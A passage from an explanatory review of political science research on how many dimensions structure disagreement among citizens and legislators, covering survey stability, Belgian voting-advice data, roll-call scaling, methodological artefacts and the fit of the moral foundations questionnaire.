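The shares follow from two kinds of correlation. Suppose for simplicity that all questions depend equally on the axis. Answers to two different questions have only γ in common, so their correlation equals the share of ideology. Answers to the same question in two interviews have both γ and ν in common, so their correlation equals the sum of the shares of ideology and idiosyncratic opinion. The share of instability is 1 minus this second correlation.

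On average, ideology accounted for 14 percent of the variation, idiosyncratic opinion for 42 percent and instability for 45 percent. Converse was right that many answers are unstable, but more than half of the variation was stable, and only about a quarter of that stable part followed the shared ideological axis.

Answers on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care depended most on the axis. Views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, yet a person's other opinions hardly predicted them. Views on trade unions were unstable and hard to predict from other opinions, and many respondents may really have had no opinion on them.

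Adding a second axis raised the share of variation explained by ideology from 14 to 24 percent and left the share due to instability unchanged. The second axis therefore explained some of what had looked like idiosyncratic opinion. About 31 percent of the variation was still stable opinion that neither axis predicted, more than the two axes explained together.

Lauderdale and colleagues also found that one axis explained 23 percent of the variation among the half of respondents who knew more about politics, but 12 percent among the half who knew less. The axis itself also differed, with attitudes to guns and unions being the best guide to other opinions in the less informed half and among the worst in the better informed half. When they applied the method to state legislators, who had answered many of the same questions only once, ideology accounted for 55 percent of the variation, compared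 with 15 percent for citizens on those questions.

The split depends on the questions and on how finely they divide opinion. When the researchers reduced each answer to its direction (left of current policy, right of it, or no change), ideology's share rose to 20 percent. People were more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. With only two interviews, a real change of mind counts as instability, though six weeks is a short time for many people to change their minds.

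### The measurement-error reply

The main objection to Converse, made by Christopher Achen in 1975, is that he blamed voters for the faults of survey questions. Even people with settled views give erratic answers to vague or badly worded questions, and erratic answers correlate weakly with everything. In *The strength of issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) proposed averaging each person's answers to many related questions so that the errors largely cancel out. Measured this way, people's preferences look much more stable and explain their votes much better.

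The shares of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 show why averaging has such a large effect. Take the average of 13 questions, all scored in the same direction. A person's position on the axis affects all 13 answers alike, so its variance stays at 1/7. The other two parts are independent from question to question, so averaging divides the variance of each by 13. Ideology's share of the average is then

(1/7) / (1/7 + 3/91 + 3/91) = 0.68

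The correlation between the first and second interviews rises from 4/7, or 0.57, for one question to 0.84 for the average of 13 questions. The same public can therefore look erratic on single questions but ideological and steady on the full scale.

But averaging removes idiosyncratic opinions as thoroughly as it removes noise. Dev's view on unemployment benefits disappears from his average even though he means it. If the questions all concern one subject, the average keeps a person's general outlook on it but still loses their opinion on each policy. Someone deciding what to do about unemployment benefits needs people's opinions on that policy more than their general outlook.

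Repeated interviews allow a fairer correction, which removes only measurement error. Without that error, two typical questions in this survey would correlate at (1/7)/(4/7), or 0.25, instead of 0.14. So measurement error considerably weakens the correlations between opinions on different questions, but they would be weak even without it.

### Twelve questionnaires in Belgium

These figures come from 13 questions in one country with two parties. Mongrain and Walgrave (2026), in *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?*, had many more answers from Belgium, which has many parties. Before the June 2024 elections, Belgians could use the Vote Test, a set of twelve voting advice applications, which are websites where people agree or disagree with policy statements and learn which parties are closest to their views. People completed the tests more than six million times and gave almost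 220 million answers.

The twelve tests contained 348 different statements, with 25 to 35 in each. The statements covered topics such as leaving NATO, returning the retirement age to 65 and allowing abortion up to 18 weeks. The designers kept only statements that clearly divided the parties, which should have made a left-right pattern easier to find. Using twelve sets of statements also makes the result less likely to depend on an unlucky choice of questions.

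All thirteen party leaders answered the same statements. Mongrain and Walgrave then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of statements correlated, ignoring the direction. They used tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely the leanings behind two yes-or-no answers go together. These are the results for the two most popular tests, one in each language:

| | Dutch: citizens | Dutch: party leaders | French: citizens | French: party leaders |
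|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of correlation | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pairs correlated at 0.2 or more | 25% | 63% | 31% | 76% |
| Pairs correlated at 0.4 or more | 4% | 36% | 4% | 48% |

The other ten tests gave similar results. The citizens' averages are strikingly close to the 0.14 that one would expect from the American survey.

The leaders' figures are much less informative than they look, because there were only seven Dutch-speaking leaders and six French-speaking ones. Suppose two statements each divide seven leaders three to four, and the answers to the two are unrelated. By chance, the ordinary correlation between them would average 0.34, ignoring its sign, which is the same as the figure for the Dutch-speaking leaders. Tetrachoric correlations would tend to be larger. With millions of citizens, the correlation between unrelated answers would be almost exactly zero.

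The leaders' answers contain real structure. Pairs of statements that correlated strongly among leaders tended to correlate strongly among citizens too, and chance would not produce such a match. But seven leaders are too few to show how much more consistent leaders are than voters. The American survey of 225 state legislators is better evidence of that difference. Mongrain and Walgrave also repeated their study in Ireland, with 34 party leaders and independent candidates, and found much the same pattern.

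The citizens' dimensions were hard to count. Standard rules for choosing the number of factors gave averages between 2.9 and 6.4 across the twelve tests, and no rule gave fewer than two for any test. For the two popular tests, Mongrain and Walgrave chose four factors. The first mainly concerned immigration and explained about 14 percent of the variation. The second was mostly about the environment among Dutch speakers and the economy among French speakers. The third and fourth had no recognisable theme, and all four together explained only about 32 percent. A model in which the researchers assigned the statements in advance to one economic and one cultural axis also fitted badly.

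Mongrain and Walgrave conclude that Belgian public opinion is "non-dimensional". Their evidence is strong that the axes explain little, but weaker that no shared axis exists, because citizens' opinions were correlated in roughly the same pattern as the leaders', though much more weakly.

The users of the Vote Test chose to take it, and the website recorded nothing about who they were. People who use such tools tend to know more about politics than average, and the promise of a voting recommendation gives them a reason to answer carefully. Both factors should make their opinions look more connected than those of other Belgians. Some people probably took a test more than once, although the researchers removed sessions that were suspiciously fast or slow. In a separate survey, 62 percent of Flemish adults said they had taken the test, which is very wide participation for a self-selected sample.

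Most of the tests, however, let users mark statements that mattered especially to them, and correlations between statements marked by the same user rose almost to the leaders' level. People may well be more consistent about what they care about, but users who mark two statements on immigration, for example, are also likely to be those with the firmest views on it. Few users marked many statements, and giving more weight to those who did so did not change the main results.

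Detailed policy statements might hide a simpler structure in people's underlying values. Mongrain and Walgrave report that Kurella and Rapp (2025) asked more abstract questions in western Europe and still found three to five dimensions among the public, depending on the country. Most party systems in the region have two main axes, one economic and one cultural. Among voters, the cultural axis split, because newer cultural issues often had little connection with older disputes about morality. A voter who takes one side on the newer issues and the opposite side on the older ones can't find a party that matches both views.

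### One axis that predicts little

Marble and Tyler tested whether extra dimensions help to predict answers not used to fit the model, which none of these counts shows. They hid a tenth of the answers and fitted models with up to 25 dimensions to the rest. The data were 645 votes by 102 US senators in 2005–07 and the answers of 2,054 Americans to 28 questions in the 2012 American National Election Studies. Models with extra dimensions did not predict significantly better than a one-dimensional model in either group, and their predictions for the public were worse.

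A single axis improved the model's predictions far more for senators than for the public. For senators, it raised the share of hidden votes predicted correctly by about 20 percentage points, to nearly 90 percent. For the public, the share rose from 62 to 69 percent. In another survey, which asked 54,068 people how they would vote on ten bills, it rose from 63 to 71 percent. The axis therefore removed about two thirds of the errors for senators but only about a fifth for the public.

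Marble and Tyler found that senators looked more consistent than survey respondents even on bills both groups had considered, so the difference in questions doesn't fully explain the gap. Public voting doesn't fully explain it either, because the gap also remained when state legislators answered Broockman's survey anonymously, with no need to please party leaders or voters.

Social background explained part of the gap. Among respondents chosen to resemble senators demographically, accuracy rose from 63 to 79 percent, still well below the accuracy for senators. Respondents who called themselves liberal or conservative and those who were older, richer or better educated were also more predictable than the public as a whole.

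However, politicians did not always look consistent. In a questionnaire for election candidates, one axis improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and a second added about 2 more. Marble and Tyler suspect the data are at fault, because question wording varied and 79 percent of the possible answers were missing. If they are right, poor data can make even politicians look unconstrained, so the most convincing comparisons are those in which both groups answered identical questions.

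Another worry is that the method might be unable to find more than one dimension, but similar models could use dozens to predict people's ratings of films on Netflix. Marble and Tyler suggest that politics and film differ because parties package policies into two competing bundles, while the market for entertainment is far more fragmented.

Their results support part of each view. Americans' opinions have one shared axis worth using, as those who believe in a low count argue, and the pair-by-pair test of Hare, Highton and Jones supports the same conclusion. But this axis leaves most disagreement unexplained, which supports those who stress idiosyncratic opinion. Of the four invented towns, the Senate is most like Alder, where one quarrel explains nearly all disagreement, and the public is most like Birch, where the same quarrel explains little.

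The finding is hard to square with the second axis that Lauderdale and colleagues found, which explained nearly as much as the first. Part of the difference comes from the measure. Suppose a question divides the public evenly, and a person's exact position on the axes explains a share s of the variation behind the answers. Someone who knows that position can predict the answer correctly with probability

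1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

With s = 0.14 this is 62 percent, and with s = 0.24 it is 66 percent. So a second axis that looks large as a share of variation adds at most about four points of accuracy. The model also has to estimate positions from a few dozen answers, and the error in those estimates could easily cancel that gain.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Marble and Tyler reached the same conclusion with a more sensitive measure, based on the probability that the model gave to each hidden answer. In simulations, their method also found the right number of dimensions in data sets of similar size. Americans may have a second axis on the particular issues in Broockman's survey that is too weak to improve predictions on other issues. The two studies agree on the more important point that the main axis explains only a small part of citizens' answers.

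### Voters who look moderate

If one axis explains so little, a person's place on it can mislead. Broockman made this point in 2016 about voters in the middle. On a scale from 1 (the most left-wing policy) to 7 (the most right-wing), one voter might choose 4 on every issue, while another chooses 1 on half the issues and 7 on the other half. Both average 4, so both look moderate, but the second voter wants drastic change on every issue.

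Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians* describes a survey designed to detect such people, which offered seven options on each of a dozen issues, including policies as extreme as a maximum income or a ban on selling birth control pills. In Broockman's data, few voters consistently chose the centrist option. Many held views further from the mainstream than their representatives did, but in no consistent direction.

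Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) replied in *Moderates* that most apparent moderates really are centrists. They pointed out that a genuine centrist will also give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, depending on which policies a survey asks about. For example, a centrist would reject both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour and cutting it to $5. The first answer looks conservative and the second liberal, but both come from the same moderate position.

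To separate centrists from people with mixed views, they built a model that sorts survey respondents into three types:

- "Downsians", named after the economist Anthony Downs, have a position on the left-right axis that shapes all their answers.
- "Conversians" have real opinions that the axis does not describe well. In the model, they all have the same probability of saying yes to a given question, though it differs between questions.
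- "Inattentives" say yes to every question with probability 0.5.

Fowler and his co-authors applied the model to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans. The model placed about three quarters of respondents in the first group, many of them near the middle of the axis. The researchers concluded that these people mostly held centrist views.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a response with the same title, argue that the model was bound to favour Downsians. If each respondent is a point on a two-dimensional map, the model represents Downsians with a whole line, but Conversians with only one point and Inattentives with another. Most respondents will be closer to the line than to either point, whatever their politics. So a voter with strong but unconnected opinions counts as ideological unless they resemble the one kind of Conversian that the model allows.

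They demonstrated this with 2,500 simulated voters who had separate views on two sets of issues. Some were liberal on the first set and conservative on the second, while others were the reverse. A left-right line described both groups equally badly, but the model labelled only one group Conversian and treated many in the other as moderates. The surveys that Fowler and his co-authors had used showed a similar pattern, and the kind of voter labelled Conversian changed from year to year.

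This objection undermines the estimate that three quarters of Americans fit the line, but it doesn't show that centrists are rare. Fowler and colleagues had also checked their classification against the minimum wage questions, and found that it helped to predict extreme answers to questions left out of the model. Some of the people they call moderates are therefore probably centrists, and the dispute is about how many. Fowler and colleagues also accept that individuals depart from the line on particular issues. They claim that the line describes most people better than the two alternatives in their model, which could be true even if the line predicted each opinion badly.

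The answer matters to a candidate who wants to win these voters. Moving to the middle on every issue will appeal to a centrist, but someone who wants both a maximum income and a ban on birth control pills may dislike the candidate's position on both.

### Whether idiosyncratic opinions affect votes

Idiosyncratic opinions would matter less if people ignored them when they voted. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty examine whether people do, using British survey data that follow the same people over time. They compare three accounts of how voters think. In the first, voters have an ideology and choose the party closest to it. In the second, most voters have few real opinions about policy beyond those they copy from their party. In the third, voters form real opinions on different sets of issues and combine them in ways that ideology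 does not predict.

Vivyan and his co-authors find that ideology and people's tendency to copy parties both explain important parts of British opinion, but that idiosyncratic opinions are also widespread and have a significant effect on how people vote. A government that wants to respond to the public therefore can't rely on voters' left-right positions alone.

They also conclude that electoral politics is "highly multidimensional" and therefore volatile. This does not contradict Marble and Tyler, who counted the axes that people share. An election can also be multidimensional in the sense that different people vote on different issues. A party can then lose a voter over a single policy, even if the voter's opinion on it doesn't predict any of their other opinions.

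## The view that parties, agendas and questionnaires produce the low count

Members of Congress can vote only on what reaches the floor, and survey respondents can answer only the questions they are asked. Some political scientists therefore argue that a count of dimensions reflects the procedure that produced the data as much as the people being studied. On this view, legislators may disagree along many dimensions, but parties and their leaders allow only one or two to appear in the votes.

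### Two parties far apart

Aldrich and Sparks, working with Jacob Montgomery, tested this idea on artificial legislatures in which they knew the true number of dimensions. They built each one as follows:

1. They gave 101 members, about as many as the US Senate has, positions on between 1 and 20 dimensions.
2. They split the members into parties of 51 and 50 and moved the parties' average positions apart, by up to 7 units, on one to four of the dimensions. Within a party, positions on each dimension had a standard deviation of 1 unit and were unrelated to positions on the others.
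3. For each vote they drew a proposal and a status quo at random. Members tended to vote for whichever was nearer, with some room for chance.
4. They kept 525 votes that were not nearly unanimous, the average number for a Senate between 1945 and 2010, and scaled them with a version of NOMINATE.

They ran 3,600 such simulations. When the parties were not separated, one axis fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was between one and three, so the program was a good guide to that number. With the parties just 3 units apart, the results looked like the real Senate's whether there were one, seven or fifteen dimensions. The main exceptions were some simulations in which the parties differed on a single dimension and one axis explained noticeably less.

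A gap of 3 units is not extreme, since by their estimate the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, had a gap of 3 or 4. The parties have since moved much further apart. In the House of 2023–24, the most conservative Democrat was to the left of the most moderate Republican, according to *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*.

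A small calculation shows why separation has this effect. Suppose a bill touches taxes, health care, farming and trade, and a member's leaning towards it is the sum of their positions on the four issues, divided by two. Within each party, the positions are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the leaning also has a standard deviation of 1. Members vote yes if their leaning is above zero. If the parties have the same average position on every issue, knowing a member's party does not help predict their vote.

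If the parties now move 4 units apart on taxes and health care only, their averages on those issues become +2 and −2. The average leaning becomes (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/2 = 2 in one party and −2 in the other. A member votes against their party only if their leaning is more than two standard deviations from the party's average, toward the other party, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. An axis that records only party therefore predicts 97.7 percent of the votes, although farming and trade count as much as taxes and health care in every member's decision.

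Hiding some votes and predicting them would not expose the problem, because party would predict the hidden votes just as well.

### Koford's objection again

The same calculation reopens Koford's dispute with Poole and Rosenthal over how well one axis can do when there are several dimensions. In 1992 the political scientist James Snyder put the success rate of a well-chosen single axis at 78 to 87 percent when the true space has two to four dimensions. Talbert and Potoski (2002) quote the passage in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*.

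Poole and Rosenthal's reply, that voting errors would bring this down to about 69 percent, assumed that members are spread evenly over a disc. If we keep their rate of error and use the polarised legislature instead, a single axis gets

0.835 × 0.977 + 0.165 × 0.023 = 0.82

or 82 percent, with four issues of equal weight. This is on the high side, since not every bill would divide the parties so neatly. Still, the reply works against a legislature without parties and much less well against one with them. Nor does it settle the matter that the main axis beat the second in all 99 Houses, because a gap between parties would produce that result too.

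### Each party on its own

Scaling each party separately may be a remedy. When Aldrich and Sparks did this in their simulations, they recovered roughly the right number of dimensions however far apart the parties were, though the result was about one too low in some polarised settings.

They then did the same with the real Senate from 1945 to 2010. For the Senate as a whole, one axis explains a growing share of the voting, and in recent years a second adds almost nothing. Within the parties, a single axis explains less, and its share has changed little since the 1960s. Within-party voting may even need slightly more dimensions in recent Senates than in earlier ones. The results looked more like a simulated legislature with five dimensions and growing polarisation than like one with a single dimension, but this was a comparison of graphs, not a formal test.

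There is convincing evidence that polarisation can hide dimensions, but weaker evidence that the Senate really has about five, because a poor fit within a party could also mean that senators' remaining differences are idiosyncratic. Of the four invented towns, each party might resemble Elm, which has several weak quarrels, or Birch, which has one. Aldrich and Sparks concede that their method would mislead if party supplied all the structure and the rest were chance, but they doubt this because senators hold consistent positions within their parties for years. To find out how many axes a party's members share, one would have to test whether further axes predict hidden votes within that party.

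The problem can also arise outside legislatures. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that if the designers of a system like Community Notes fix the number of axes at one, no one can tell from the system's own output whether that was a mistake.

### Teamwork and the Confederate House

In these simulations every member votes sincerely, and the count is misleading only because of how the parties are spaced. Frances Lee made a stronger claim in *Beyond Ideology* (2009), a review of what Senate roll calls were about. As Aldrich and Sparks summarise it, Lee argues that much of the first dimension reflects partisan teamwork and may have little to do with what senators believe. Many votes with no apparent ideological content, such as those on distributing public money, still divide the parties and so fit the left-right axis well.

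On this view, the axis is whatever the parties are fighting about at the time. Votes on civil rights and abortion once cut across it but now follow it. The roll calls would look the same whether members' beliefs on these subjects had become more closely tied to their economic views or the parties had simply taken sides.

The Confederate House of Representatives of the 1860s comes close to being a Congress without parties, since its members and business were similar. *Prospectus and Outline* (2023), a plan for a longer study of the two wartime legislatures, notes that the same five issues took up most roll calls in both: conscription, habeas corpus, slavery, the seizure of goods for the army, and war finance. It also describes two findings by Jeffery Jenkins. In 1999 he reported that voting had much more spatial structure in the US House than in the Confederate House. Most research finds that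 members of Congress keep one ideological position for their whole careers, as Jenkins (2000) notes in *Examining the robustness of ideological voting*, but he found no such continuity among men who had served in the US House and then in the Confederate House.

The comparison is imperfect because the Confederacy was a new state fighting for survival, and everyone in its House had sided with the South, which removed the main quarrel of the 1850s. Jenkins's results also show that voting lost structure, which doesn't mean it had more dimensions. Without parties, members' votes may simply have become harder to predict from any shared factor.

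If parties produce the structure, one axis should also work less well where the party system is more complex. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* notes that the standard methods, developed for the US Congress and its stable two-party system, work poorly in South Korea. Aldrich and Sparks mention similar results from American state legislatures without strong two-party competition.

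Ordinary citizens have no party leaders to obey, so if parties were hiding many strong dimensions, surveys of the public should reveal them. But Marble and Tyler found only one weak axis. This suggests that parties do more to strengthen a weak pattern of disagreement than to hide additional dimensions, unless survey questions leave out the same disagreements that legislatures do.

### What reaches the floor

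Leaders also influence the count by deciding what members vote on. Ringenberg (2012), in *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting*, gives the example of Barack Obama's health care law. About 40 moderate Democrats threatened to block the bill over a possible loophole that would let public money pay for abortions. The Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, needed their votes, so she had to allow a roll call on an amendment to restrict such funding. It passed with the support of 64 Democrats, including two liberal committee chairmen who strongly backed the rest of the bill. If Pelosi had been able to refuse, this split would not appear in the voting record. Ringenberg's wider results suggest that in the Clinton years parties held their members together on procedural votes, but members reverted to their own views on the issue when a vote changed the content of policy.

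To see disagreements that never reach a floor vote, Talbert and Potoski studied cosponsorship, in which members add their names to a colleague's bill. They collected 6,455 bills with at least one cosponsor and 2,415 floor votes from the House of 1993–96, and applied NOMINATE to each set, leaving out bills that fewer than 2.5 percent of members had cosponsored. They counted a dimension if it raised the PRE by more than 2 percentage points and had a recognisable subject. They concluded that cosponsorship has three to five dimensions, while floor voting has one. The contrast is real but smaller than their summary implies, because floor voting would have two dimensions by the 2-point rule alone, as its second dimension passes the threshold in both Congresses.

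They described four cosponsorship axes in detail for 1995–96. The third column of this table shows how strongly members' positions correlated with those from the previous Congress. The last column shows how much of the variation the researchers could explain from members' party, district and foreign affairs committee work.

| Axis | What is at either end | Correlation with 1993–94 | Variation explained |
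|---|---|---|---|
| First | Raising or repealing the minimum wage, and other party issues | 0.76 | 76% |
| Second | Crime and foreign affairs, or civil rights | 0.32 | 10% |
| Third | Support for farming, or protection of the environment | 0.70 | 43% |
| Fourth | Lower taxes and less regulation, or a balanced budget | 0.34 | 21% |

The third axis is the most convincing addition. It persisted after the Republicans took control of the House, and it put Democrats from poor rural districts in the South at the opposite end from suburban Republicans who wanted to abolish price supports for peanuts and sugar. The second and fourth axes are much less stable.

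Cosponsorship also differs from a vote as evidence, because a member who didn't sign a bill may have opposed it, been indifferent to it or never heard of it. The bills Talbert and Potoski collected had only 14 to 16 cosponsors on average. They argue that this makes their estimates noisier without inflating the number of dimensions.

### Pooling votes and ignoring their order

The number of dimensions found in the same floor votes depends on how one groups them. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) analysed votes from 1955 to 2008 by bill, by policy area and by Congress. Most major bills had more than one dimension. As the researchers pooled more votes, fewer dimensions appeared and the left-right axis became more dominant.

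A hypothetical legislature holds ten votes on each of ten bills. On every bill, six votes follow the left-right axis and four follow a dispute specific to that bill, such as which states get dams. A researcher who studies a single bill would find that the dispute forms a second axis, which explains 40 percent of the votes. If she pooled all hundred votes, the left-right axis would explain 60 percent and each dispute only 4 percent, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

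Whether pooling votes hides real dimensions depends on the purpose of the analysis. An axis that matters for only one bill does not help predict answers to many separate questions, so it isn't a dimension of disagreement in the usual sense. Roberts and colleagues reply that most theories about Congress concern particular bills, where a dispute specific to the bill may decide the result. But models of short series of votes are easy to overfit. With 435 members and ten votes, each added axis adds 445 parameters, one for each member and each vote, to fit 4,350 choices. That is about one parameter for every ten choices.

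The standard programs also ignore the order of votes, and Clinton and Meirowitz (2001) show in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model* that this can hide a dimension. If a proposal fails, the last one that passed stands. In the first Congress, a vote for a 4 percent interest rate on the war debt would have been a vote to raise the rate if an earlier proposal of 3 percent had passed, and to lower it from 6 percent if that proposal had failed.

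In their example, three members vote on proposals A, B and C in turn:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | yes |

A program that ignores the order of these votes can fit them perfectly on one line. But A passes and B fails, so the third vote is between A and C. The first two votes imply that A lies between members 1 and 3 on any such line, so any move away from A would take policy further from one of them. Since all three vote to move, there must be a second dimension.

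### Curved axes

Some methods err in the other direction and create dimensions that don't exist. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) mapped 401 members of the House by how often each pair disagreed in 669 votes in 2005. Each party formed a horseshoe. A horseshoe takes up at least two dimensions, but they proved that people who differ only in their place on a single line will form a horseshoe if the method treats long distances as less informative than short ones.

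They measured the distance between two members as 1 − exp(−d), where d is roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. Suppose three members stand on a line, with neighbours disagreeing on half the votes and the two end members on all of them. The formula puts neighbours 0.39 apart and the end members 0.63 apart. On a straight line the end members would have to be nearly 0.8 apart, so the map can fit all three distances only by placing the middle member off the line. A similar error made Heckman and Snyder's linear model need three factors for four members on one line.

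Factor analysis of surveys can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose five people's positions on taxation are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their agreement with the statement "taxes are about right" is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. Their positions completely determine their answers, yet the correlation is zero because agreement rises and then falls. Factor analysis works from correlations, so it assigns the statement to a separate factor, even though these people disagree along only one dimension. The separate factor measures how far each person is from the middle of that dimension.

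Vanschuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, report that data of this kind often produce an artificial extra factor. *Measuring bipolar constructs but finding monopolar factors* gives an example from psychology. Answers from 298 people to questions about well-being split into two weakly related factors, although the results were consistent with a single bipolar scale.

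Cosponsorship may suffer from this problem too. If members sign bills close to their own position and ignore those on either side, moderates will sign moderate bills and members at both extremes will not. An extra axis could then appear that separates moderates from both extremes. This could hardly explain an axis about peanuts, however.

### Ends against the middle

The usual voting formula has the same weakness. Its term α + β·γ rises or falls steadily with a person's position, so the formula can't represent a vote in which both extremes oppose the centre.

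In February 2019, for example, the House voted on a deal to end a partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it had no money for a border wall, and some liberal Democrats opposed it because it did too little to cut funding for border detention. The House had divided in a similar way over its rules for that Congress. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) reports that all 230 Democrats present voted to take up the rules and all 197 Republicans voted against. But three Democrats joined most Republicans in voting against the rules themselves. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) identifies two of them as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, both often placed at the far end of their party.

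Votes like these lead one-axis models to place the Squad too near the Republicans. A second axis fixes this by putting both extremes at one end and the centre at the other, but it describes a real dimension only if the extremes share some cause.

*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery 2020) uses a model with one axis but two kinds of no vote, one from the left and one from the right. The probability of voting no is the sum of the probabilities of each kind. In about a quarter of the divided US Supreme Court cases studied, the most liberal and the most conservative justices were on the same side. In a 2015 case about a Maryland tax, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they rejected the constitutional doctrine the majority had used, while Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan dissented because they accepted the doctrine but thought it allowed the tax. Such a case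 gives the usual model no information about the justices. The new model can use it, though its accuracy across all the divided cases is only slightly higher, at 87.4 percent versus 87.0.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated two-dimensional votes to check that they had not just rediscovered a hidden second dimension. Their model gave almost the same positions as the first axis of NOMINATE, with a correlation of 0.99, so a second dimension does not normally distort its estimates. They accept that one could construct cases in which it would. The published version (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) extends the model to surveys, where two people can also reject the same statement for opposite reasons.

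### The choice of questions

Changing the questions on a questionnaire can add or remove a dimension even if the respondents' views stay the same. If we drop the questions on cannabis and assisted dying from the example of the six people, a single line fits 17 of the remaining 18 answers, and Eva looks like any other conservative.

Suppose people differ on two unrelated axes, one about money and one about private life, and each survey question depends entirely on one of them. In a survey with 18 questions about money and two about private life, the money axis explains 90 percent of the variation and the private-life axis 10 percent. With ten questions on each subject, each axis explains half.

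Factor analysis also needs at least two questions on a subject to detect an axis. If a survey has only one question on religion, a religious axis that millions of people share will look like idiosyncratic opinion. Some of the stable opinion that Lauderdale and his co-authors couldn't explain may therefore belong to axes that 13 questions were too few to reveal. Conversely, five versions of the same question about immigration will correlate strongly and form an immigration factor. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement they are given can also add a factor.

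Researchers usually take their questions from current politics, so parties influence surveys as well as votes. The Belgian Vote Test, for example, was designed to include only statements that divided the parties. Such a survey is unlikely to include a disagreement that splits every party internally. This weakens the argument that surveys of the public would have revealed any dimensions that parties hide.

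Most of the errors that affect roll calls make the count too low, while several that affect surveys make it too high. The one or two dimensions found in Congress are therefore best read as a minimum for legislators' disagreements. The three to six found in Belgium may be too many for the statements in the tests, but they are weak evidence about subjects the tests left out.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Effect on the count |
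|---|---|---|
| Parties far apart | The gap between parties swamps other differences | Down |
| Party teamwork | Members vote as a side on matters unrelated to ideology | Down |
| Control of the agenda | Issues that would split a party don't reach a vote | Down |
| Pooling votes on many bills | Quarrels specific to one bill look like noise | Down |
| Ignoring the order of votes | The model misjudges what a no vote would bring about | Down |
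| Missing subjects | An axis with one question or none can't appear | Down |
| Small samples | Cautious criteria reject real but weak axes | Down |
| Repeated questions | Similar wording creates a factor of its own | Up |
| Curvature | The method bends one axis into two | Up |
| Ends against the middle | Opposite extremes look like allies on a second axis | Up |
| Overfitting | Extra axes fit chance variation | Up |

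## Whether moral values have fewer dimensions than policy opinions

People's opinions about a policy depend on what they expect it to do as well as on what they value. Two people who care equally about the poor can disagree about the minimum wage because one of them expects it to destroy jobs. Policy opinions could therefore have many dimensions even if the values behind them had few. Surveys of policy opinions may miss this simpler structure, and someone combining many people's views might do better to work with the values. Psychologists have long tried to count these values, and their answers include one, two, five, six and seven.

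### Moral foundations theory

The best-known count comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. They searched anthropology and evolutionary psychology for moral concerns found in many cultures, and proposed five foundations on which each culture builds its own morality.

The theory's developers later designed a questionnaire with 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they judge right and wrong. In the other half, they say how far they agree with a statement. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, give these examples, among others:

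| Foundation | Concern | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering | Relevance of "whether or not someone was cruel" |
| Fairness | Unequal treatment and cheating | Relevance of "whether or not some people were treated differently than others" |
| Loyalty | Duties to one's group | "I am proud of my country's history" |
| Authority | Hierarchy and tradition | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" |
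| Purity, or sanctity | Bodily and spiritual contamination | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" |

The developers call care and fairness "individualising" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher on the individualising values, and conservatives higher on the binding ones.

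Moral foundations differ somewhat from dimensions of disagreement. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) list the criteria for a foundation: people often apply the concern when judging others, react to it quickly and emotionally, and share it across many cultures, and there is evidence that it is partly innate and a good evolutionary explanation for it. A concern could meet all these criteria even if everyone shared it equally, and it would then add no dimension of disagreement. A factor analysis of the questionnaire can therefore show how many scores it takes to describe people's differences, but not how many moral instincts evolution produced.

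### What it means for five factors to fit

In 2011 the questionnaire's designers used answers from 34,476 people to compare models with one to six factors, and preferred the model with five correlated factors. Zakharin and Bates point out that this model fitted better than the alternatives but still didn't fit well.

To fit such a model, a program chooses the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations between questions. The statistic χ² measures the mismatch that remains. Even if the model were true, chance would make χ² about as large as the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of observed quantities the model has to reproduce minus the number it can adjust. Two common measures of fit start from the excess:

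RMSEA = √( (χ² − df) / (df · (N − 1)) )

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here N is the number of people, and χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which no two questions are correlated. RMSEA measures mismatch per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline's mismatch that the factors remove, much as the PRE is the share of guessing errors that a spatial model removes. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, use typical cut-offs and call a fit good if RMSEA is below 0.06 and CFI above 0.95, and acceptable at 0.08 and 0.90.

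Zakharin and Bates fitted the five-factor model to the answers of 2,039 people in Britain (χ² = 4,752, df = 395). The RMSEA of 0.074 was acceptable, but the CFI of 0.724 was far too low. They also collected 19 published results for versions of the questionnaire, and none reached a CFI of 0.95.

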